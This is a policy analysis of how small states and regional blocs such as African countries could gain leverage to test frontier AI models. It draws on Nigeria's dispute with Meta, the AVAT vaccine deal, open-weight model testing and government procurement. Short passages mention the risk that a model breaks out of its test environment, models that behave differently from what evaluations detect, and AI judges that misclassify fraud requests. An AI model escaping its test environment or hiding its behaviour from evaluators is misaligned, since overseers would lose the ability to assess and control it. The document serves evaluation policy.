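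The FCCPC refused to reconsider. It called the warning an attempt to turn the public against it and, according to Nairametrics (2025), insisted that Meta still had to change its practices. The regulator also had some support from people who stood to lose the services. ARTICLE 19's *Nigeria’s users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (2025), a statement signed by several African digital rights organisations, called a withdrawal an attack on free expression but told Meta to obey the tribunal.

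All three Meta services were still running two months after the deadline, though Techpoint Africa (2025) could not establish whether the company had paid the $220 million.

### What the privacy regulator gave up

Meta did much better against the NDPC. The two signed a settlement on 30 October 2025, and a court adopted it four days later. The NDPC cancelled its fine, and Meta agreed to pay only the commission's legal fees. The public learned the terms in April 2026, when the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies. Its report, carried by allAfrica as *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), compares the settlement with the original orders.

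| What the NDPC ordered in February 2025 | What Meta agreed to in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Get express consent before using personal data for targeted advertising | Rely on "an appropriate lawful basis" |
| Stop sending data abroad without the NDPC's approval | Have safeguards for transfers abroad |
| Assess how its algorithms affect human rights and democracy | Meet the law's general requirements for impact assessments |
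| Stop collecting data about people who don't use its services | Nothing specific |
| Link to videos about the dangers of unlawful data processing | Nothing |

Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that the law already required what Meta had promised. The NDPC's spokesman, Itunu Dosekun, said the commission preferred correcting breaches to relying on fines, and wanted "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses". The NDPC can still act against future breaches.

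Nigeria therefore prevailed in one sense, since Meta didn't leave and the competition penalty survived the appeal. But the NDPC's case is the closer parallel to a demand for evaluation access, because it tried to change how Meta ran its systems, and the NDPC mostly failed to get those changes. Meta's shutdown warning may have contributed, since Meta was mainly complaining about the NDPC's orders. The risk that the court would rule against the commission may also have contributed.

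Ndatse also saw no strong evidence that Meta had begun treating Nigerians' data differently. He said the privacy controls Nigerians have are part of a global system shaped by stricter rules in places such as Europe. If he is right, the *de facto* Brussels effect has done more for Nigerian users than the settlement has.

### How Facebook differs from a frontier model

Meta had strong commercial reasons to stay. It earns money from advertisers who want to reach Nigerians, so it would lose income if its users there left, even though they pay nothing. The NDPC put the number of people affected at more than 60 million. If each brought in $5 a year (an invented figure), Meta would earn $300 million a year from them, about as much as the fines. A company that expects to operate in Nigeria for decades would rather pay the fines once than leave.

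A social network also becomes less valuable to users in other countries when one country drops out. A Nigerian in London uses Facebook partly because her family in Lagos does. Claude doesn't lose value this way, since a programmer in London gets the same answers whether or not anyone in Lagos has an account.

Fines on the same scale would probably drive a frontier developer out. Nigeria's economy is about twice the size of Kenya's, so by the method used earlier, the Nigerian market would be worth roughly $40 million a year in profit to Anthropic. Fines of $290 million would equal about seven years of that profit. Nigeria could avoid this by setting a smaller fine, but that would put less pressure on Anthropic to hand over a model without safeguards.

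On the other hand, Nigeria could carry out a ban on a frontier model more easily than a ban on Facebook. Blocking Facebook would anger tens of millions of people and cut off small businesses that find their customers there, while relatively few Nigerians would notice the loss of Claude, and they could switch to ChatGPT. So p may be higher for Claude than for Facebook, but L is so much smaller that Nigeria still has more leverage over Meta. Its leverage over OpenAI, which has also begun to sell advertising, is somewhere in between.

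### The vaccine pool of 2021

African states have already bargained jointly with a large American company, though for Covid-19 vaccines, which they needed much more urgently than access to frontier AI models. In March 2021 the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust (AVAT), which the African Union had set up to buy the vaccines, signed an agreement with Johnson & Johnson for up to 220 million doses of its single-shot vaccine, with an option on another 180 million.

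AVAT combined the orders in stages. Governments chose how much to buy through an online marketplace, the African Medical Supplies Platform, with shares based on population. The African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank) offered manufacturers up to $2 billion in guarantees, so they didn't have to rely on each finance ministry to pay. AVAT then signed a single contract, and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, helped with delivery.

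Richer buyers had signed months earlier:

| Buyer | Agreement with Johnson & Johnson | Doses ordered | Further doses on option | First deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | August 2020 | 100 million | 200 million | March 2021 |
| European Union | October 2020 | 200 million | 200 million | April 2021 |
| AVAT | March 2021 | Up to 220 million | 180 million | August 2021 |

AVAT could buy as many doses in total as the EU, but for three times as many people. The first monthly shipment, in August 2021, was 6.4 million doses, and AVAT expected delivery of the full 220 million to take until September 2022. When the first shipment left, about 60% of adults in the EU were fully vaccinated, compared with about 2% of Africa's population.

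The Americans and Europeans got vaccines earlier largely because they had ordered before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. A government that bought early could lose its money if the trials failed, and rich countries could spread that risk across several vaccines. By the time AVAT signed, the vaccine had been through its trials, and other buyers had claimed much of the early supply.

A contract didn't guarantee African buyers priority either. In the summer of 2021, Johnson & Johnson was sending doses bottled in South Africa to Europe. The company stopped after African leaders objected, and the EU agreed to return some of the doses. Governments also interfered with vaccine supply, as the US did with Claude in June 2026. India restricted vaccine exports the month AVAT signed, cutting off the main source of the AstraZeneca doses that many African countries expected through Covax, the global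 vaccine-sharing programme.

### What evaluators could copy

AVAT worked partly because Johnson & Johnson already wanted to sell vaccines. At the $10 a dose that the US paid, AVAT's 220 million doses would be worth $2.2 billion, about twice what Anthropic is estimated to earn in all of Africa in a year. An evaluator asking for access to a model without safeguards has no comparable purchase to offer. It could pay for its tests, but a few hundred runs of the British attack simulation would cost around $1 million at Fable 5's launch prices, far too little to persuade an unwilling developer to grant that access.

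Vaccine buyers also had a good reason to contribute, because AVAT supplied only the countries that ordered from it. But anyone can read a regional evaluator's published results, so ministers may let their neighbours fund the laboratory.

Other features of the deal would transfer better. AVAT didn't need every government to agree, since each chose whether to order. An African evaluator could also start with perhaps five or six willing states and avoid the consensus rule, which can let one member block a bloc's threat.

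The Afreximbank guarantee addressed the seller's main worry, non-payment. An AI developer worries more about leaks, so it would want a guarantee of security, such as one well-protected laboratory under a body that accepts liability for losses. A $2 billion fund could in principle cover the $500 million expected loss assumed earlier for access without safeguards. But that figure is an average over many outcomes, most of them harmless, and an actual theft could cost far more and would leave the developer unable to retrieve the model.

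AVAT's option may be the most useful idea to borrow, because late test results are worth much less, whereas a late vaccine still protects people. ENISA spent months negotiating for access to Mythos and got Mythos 5 after Anthropic had released its successor. An evaluator that obtained access to one model, with an option to test the next two on the same terms, would not have to negotiate again for each one. The developer might want the right to suspend the arrangement after a security breach.

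### Why no African bloc has asked

There is no public record of the African Union, or a sub-regional bloc such as ECOWAS in West Africa, asking a developer for evaluation access. The Union's 2024 AI strategy calls for cooperation between its members and for managing AI's risks, but it makes no joint demand on developers. Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* describes a new council that will advise governments on subjects including technology rules, local languages and data ownership. The council could recommend a joint request, but it could not impose a ban.

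Many African officials and companies seem to consider infrastructure more urgent than access to frontier models for testing. AIthropology Lab's *Accra and the struggle to build African AI* (2026), a report from a summit in Ghana in September, cites figures showing that 5G networks reach about 12% of Africans, compared with 74% of Europeans. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but about 0.6% of its data centre capacity. When four undersea cables failed off Côte d'Ivoire in March 2024, 13 countries had internet disruptions. Ministers facing these problems may reasonably put off asking for testing access.

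Several speakers in Accra nonetheless made arguments that support pooling. Reginald Ankrah said that institutions in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire had developed a health system together, then found that the two countries' rules were incompatible. He complained that African states demand sovereignty from foreign companies while keeping barriers against each other. George Gabla, a technology executive, argued that Africa needs only enough capacity to preserve its bargaining power, not a Silicon Valley of its own. An evaluator is a fairly cheap form of such capacity because it doesn't need its own frontier model.

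Joseph Kweku Assan said that pooling may not happen because countries and organisations may compete when resources are scarce instead of building something together. He saw bodies such as the African Union and the African Development Bank as a possible basis for technological cooperation, but thought that shared development had always lagged behind the political and diplomatic sides of Pan-Africanism.

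Rwanda is an example of what a government can get by itself. In February 2026 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic covering health, education and the public sector. Anthropic says government developers will get Claude and its coding tool, along with training and API credits, and describes the agreement as its first of this breadth with an African government. The announced terms don't include evaluation access. They closely resemble the free accounts and training that broke up the bloc in the example of ten states, although there was no bloc for Rwanda to leave. Rwandan officials will depend more on Claude as a result, so a ban on it would hurt them more.

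Alayande, a critic of the deal, told Devex that training public-sector programmers on one company's tools risks locking Rwanda in, and that governments should invest in computing capacity and AI systems they control. He was not discussing joint bargaining, but such investments would help with it by giving Rwanda a better alternative if talks failed. They could also take money and engineers that a regional evaluator would need.

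### Does a local office have to come first?

Arnold Kavaarpuo, who runs Ghana's Data Protection Commission, made the Accra summit's most direct argument about market access. He distinguished between global companies that serve a country from abroad and those that are established there, including for tax. In his view, regulation has real effects only on companies with an effective local presence. Once a company has that presence, the state can set conditions for entering the market, control which data go into a model and examine how the model's decisions affect people.

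This argument is convincing for fines. A court can reach a local subsidiary's bank account, contracts and staff, but a company without a subsidiary can ignore a Ghanaian fine at little risk. If Ghana copied the EU's fines for refusing an evaluation, it might have no practical way to collect one from a developer without an African office, such as Anthropic in late 2025.

A government can block an AI service even if the developer has no local office. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok by controlling access from their own territory, and OpenAI complied with Italy's order in 2023 before it had a legal establishment in the EU. But a developer with an office in Accra would still keep its models on servers elsewhere, so Ghana's inspectors could question its sales staff but would need the company's cooperation to test the models.

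A government can also use a ban to obtain a local presence. Nigeria blocked Twitter in June 2021 and restored it seven months later, saying that Twitter had agreed to register a company there and appoint a representative. Premium Times notes that the deal itself remains secret. Twitter had earlier chosen Ghana for its first African office, but it dismissed nearly all the staff there after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. A local presence gives a regulator leverage only while the company thinks the market is worth an office.

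Requiring an office in every country could keep developers out, because most African markets are too small to justify the cost. If a company stays away, the government has no subsidiary to fine and no sales to ban. African states could reduce the cost by accepting one representative for all of them, much as the EU's AI Act lets a foreign developer appoint a single representative for the whole Union. Kavaarpuo already chairs a group within the network of African data protection authorities that is working on common mechanisms for moving data across borders. States could reach a similar agreement on legal representation without first threatening a ban, and it would give all participating states a company they could hold responsible.

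## What blocs with small markets can use besides sales

A bloc with few paying customers can do little to raise L, the profit a developer would lose from a ban. But it may be able to make the threat of a ban more credible (p), lower the cost of granting access (C), or make the developer's home government more likely to allow access (m). It can also test models that it doesn't need anyone's permission to use.

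### Testing Chinese open-weight models

An evaluator that downloads an open-weight model can run it privately, retrain it and inspect its internals. This provides almost every level of evaluation access, but not testing before release. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese.

One of them is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average in the 32-step attack on a corporate network and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best US models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none, though its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

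A criminal who downloads Kimi K3 can sometimes use it to take over a small, weakly defended network, with no developer watching. For a bank in Nairobi or Hanoi, this may be more urgent than anything about Mythos.

The estimated gap between open and closed models varies by skill. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap in general capability at four months in early 2026. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The gap has probably narrowed. The Decoder cites a British estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

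ENISA got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners did. If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones in hacking, an agency that waited would have a similarly capable open model three or four months after ENISA got access. So waiting is a fairly good substitute for negotiating when the aim is to measure what attackers will soon be able to do.

Testing an open model such as Kimi K3 is a poor substitute for examining a particular closed model. It can't show whether Fable 5's classifiers work, or whether OpenAI's next model will break out of its test environment, because those risks depend on how each developer trained and protected its model. Ordinary tests may also miss risks in the open model itself. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may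 not detect, although the committee also wants to promote American alternatives.

Open models also raise p in bargaining with closed developers, because a bloc that bans Claude would lose some months of progress rather than all access to AI. The committee found that Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy, which suggests that many businesses can manage with them. But customers who have already switched no longer pay Anthropic. If half of its African business moved to Kimi K3, the lower estimate of its loss from a one-year ban would fall from $400 million to $200 million, and p would have to double to offset this.

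The supply of new open models is not guaranteed either. The committee describes open release as a Chinese strategy to create dependence abroad and says "the monetization phase has begun". If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, a region would keep the ones it had downloaded, but these would soon be out of date.

Evaluators also need computing power. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and judged only two to be highly independent: a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda and a South African project on sentiment in tweets. Both teams designed their own tests and controlled the resources used to run them. Sunbird needed only about 20 hours on high-end chips, which a grant paid for. Testing a model like Kimi K3 would cost far more, but several states could share the hardware without needing any developer's agreement.

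### Writing testing rights into government contracts

A government can make testing a condition of its own purchases without banning anything. If a supplier refuses, the government buys from another one, and private customers are unaffected. The probability that the government carries out its threat, p, is therefore much higher than for a ban, but the supplier's loss, L, shrinks to the profit on government business.

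Public bodies that buy AI can already use model clauses published by a group of European procurement specialists, which build on clauses Amsterdam wrote for its own suppliers. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to cooperate with audits by the buyer or someone acting for it. A health ministry that used this clause could appoint a regional evaluator as its auditor.

The clauses are voluntary and cover only the product the government bought. A ministry that buys Claude can audit it with its safeguards on, but the clauses give it no right to the version without safeguards or to next year's model. A local software company that builds on Claude can't provide the version without safeguards because it doesn't have it. To get deeper access, a government would have to sign with the developer itself and write that access into the contract.

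Joint purchasing would add a lot of leverage, because most governments buy too little on their own. If governments account for a tenth of Anthropic's sales in each region (an invented share), the lower estimates put its annual profit from Kenya's government at $1.8 million, from Africa's governments at $40 million and from Southeast Asia's at $60 million. If access costs Anthropic $10 million, Kenya would not get it even if it were certain to stop buying when refused. Africa's governments together would get it if Anthropic saw more than a one in four chance of losing their contract. All three amounts are far below the $500 million assumed cost of access to a model without safeguards.

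A government that gets Claude through donated credits, as Rwanda does, has no payments to withhold as leverage. Developers may also turn down public money over the conditions attached to it, as Anthropic's dispute with the US military showed, though they might object less to testing.

The US trade agreements would leave this route open to Malaysia and Indonesia but not to Cambodia. At the Accra summit, the Ghanaian regulator Arnold Kavaarpuo recommended using procurement this way. AIthropology Lab reports that he wanted contracts to require auditability, portability and a real ability to change suppliers.

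### Languages, data and sites for data centres

A region can also offset part of C by offering something the developer needs. Native speakers are the clearest example. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a test of AI agents in nine languages, in which two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. The judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. When they disagreed, the judges were usually too lenient. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as benign.

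Developers therefore can't yet automate this work well, and some governments know how to organise it. In 2025, for example, Singapore ran an exercise that tested models in ten Asia-Pacific languages across nine countries, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

So far, evaluators who offer language expertise have mostly received the most limited kind of access. The African research community Masakhane translated two English benchmarks into six African languages and tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on them. OpenAI contributed free credits, but the team could see only the models' inputs and outputs. Adan and colleagues found that none of the developers' credit programmes offers long-term access that renews automatically. Developers can also hire Swahili speakers directly, so no government controls the supply of speakers.

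Governments have more control over some data, such as health records or reports of bank fraud. At the Accra summit, Darlington Akogo of the Ghanaian company minoHealth AI Labs estimated that paying each of 30 million Ghanaians $10 for their data would cost $300 million. He argued that people could be repaid in other ways, citing a pest-detection project that gave the finished tool back to cashew farmers for free. A ministry could likewise ask for testing rights in return for data, but it would have to do so before handing the data over, because a developer cannot easily remove data from a trained model.

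Data centre sites and electricity are worth more to developers than sales in a small market. In July 2025, Britain and OpenAI signed a memorandum in which OpenAI agreed to explore investing in British data centres and to share more technical information with UK AISI. The memorandum shows that one agreement can cover both investment and information sharing. It is weak evidence that OpenAI offered information in return for sites or electricity, because it isn't binding and UK AISI had already tested an OpenAI model before release the previous year.

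Africa has too little data centre capacity to offer much now. Southeast Asia has more, particularly in the Malaysian state of Johor, next to Singapore. But Naa Adoley Azu, a policy researcher, pointed out in Accra that hosting a data centre doesn't guarantee a country sovereignty if its institutions can't audit what happens inside. The host has to write testing into the deal, and its best chance to do so is while the developer is still comparing sites. The developer can't move the data centre after it is built, but a government that exploited this would scare off future investors.

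### Relying on a trusted institute

A small bloc can ask an established evaluator to make the request on its behalf. This lowers C, because the developer doesn't have to trust a new laboratory. It may also raise m if the evaluator has close ties to the US government.

Kenya and Singapore already belong to a suitable group, the international network of AI safety institutes, along with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea and the US. The network has published three joint exercises, and Adan and colleagues had found no newer one by October 2026.

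| Exercise | Models | Who ran the main tests | Kenya's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | US, Britain and Singapore | Not documented |
| Safety across languages, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (open-weight) | Singapore | Annotated and analysed answers in Swahili |
| AI agents: fraud and data leaks, mid-2025 | One closed and one open-weight, both unnamed | Singapore | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated and annotated |
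| AI agents: hacking, mid-2025 | Two open-weight, both unnamed | Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia | Helped analyse the results |

The testers didn't need a developer to give them access to the open-weight models. The network withheld the closed agent's name, so outsiders can't tell whether its developer gave the testers anything beyond a customer account. These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and they are not evidence that the network can obtain a frontier model.

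Its two most powerful members have deeper access, but they use it together. For the Kimi K3 comparison, UK AISI and CAISI tested American closed models with system-level safeguards switched off. Other members could read the results but did not get access to the models. Canada is a rich US ally, but it and Kenya are the only members with no record of running a model in any joint exercise. Adan and colleagues caution that Canada may have chosen that role.

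A bloc might do better by asking its ally to run tests on its behalf. Singapore ran Kenya's ten fraud tasks, out of about 156 tasks in each language. If UK AISI ran a larger Swahili set on a model without safeguards, Kenya would learn what it needed and the developer wouldn't have to give anyone new access to the model. The developer's contract with UK AISI might still prevent it from sharing the results with Kenya, and the AI Office faces legal limits on sharing its own results. Kenya would also have to accept the ally's scoring and its choice of which tests to run first. Adan and colleagues want each participant in a joint exercise to have direct access to the models and to lead the testing of at least one type of harm.

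Washington's September request to delay British testing showed that the ally's own access may not last. CAISI (2026) says it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, so a small bloc can't assume CAISI will press an American company on the bloc's behalf.

### Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board

Middle powers have started looking for arrangements that depend less on the United States. Canada's June 2026 AI strategy proposes a multilateral alliance to strengthen its autonomy in critical AI technologies, according to the Western Standard. In September, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing a new safety organisation with his foreign counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). That week, Canada and 19 other countries called at the United Nations for stronger oversight of AI,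 while the US rejected any push to regulate it (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

The proposed organisation, the Technology Stability Board, has some support in Europe. Uuk reports that the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to back it. The board did not yet exist on 3 December, when Solomon told reporters that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

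A coalition of middle powers could have a large L. The method used earlier puts Anthropic's annual revenue from Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia at nearly $5 billion, and adding Southeast Asia and Africa raises it to about $7 billion, as much as from the EU. But p would be low, because these governments have proposed oversight, not a joint ban, and most of them rely on the US for their defence. The coalition would probably help more by raising m, because Washington may find it harder to refuse Japan and Britain together than to refuse Kenya.

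The board's name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. That body coordinates financial regulators, decides by consensus and cannot compel its members. Indonesia and Singapore belong to it, but South Africa is the only African member, and most other African states can at best take part through regional consultative groups. If Canada copied this design, African states would have little say over which models the board asked to test. They could ask for a seat for the African Union, which has had one in the G20 since 2023.
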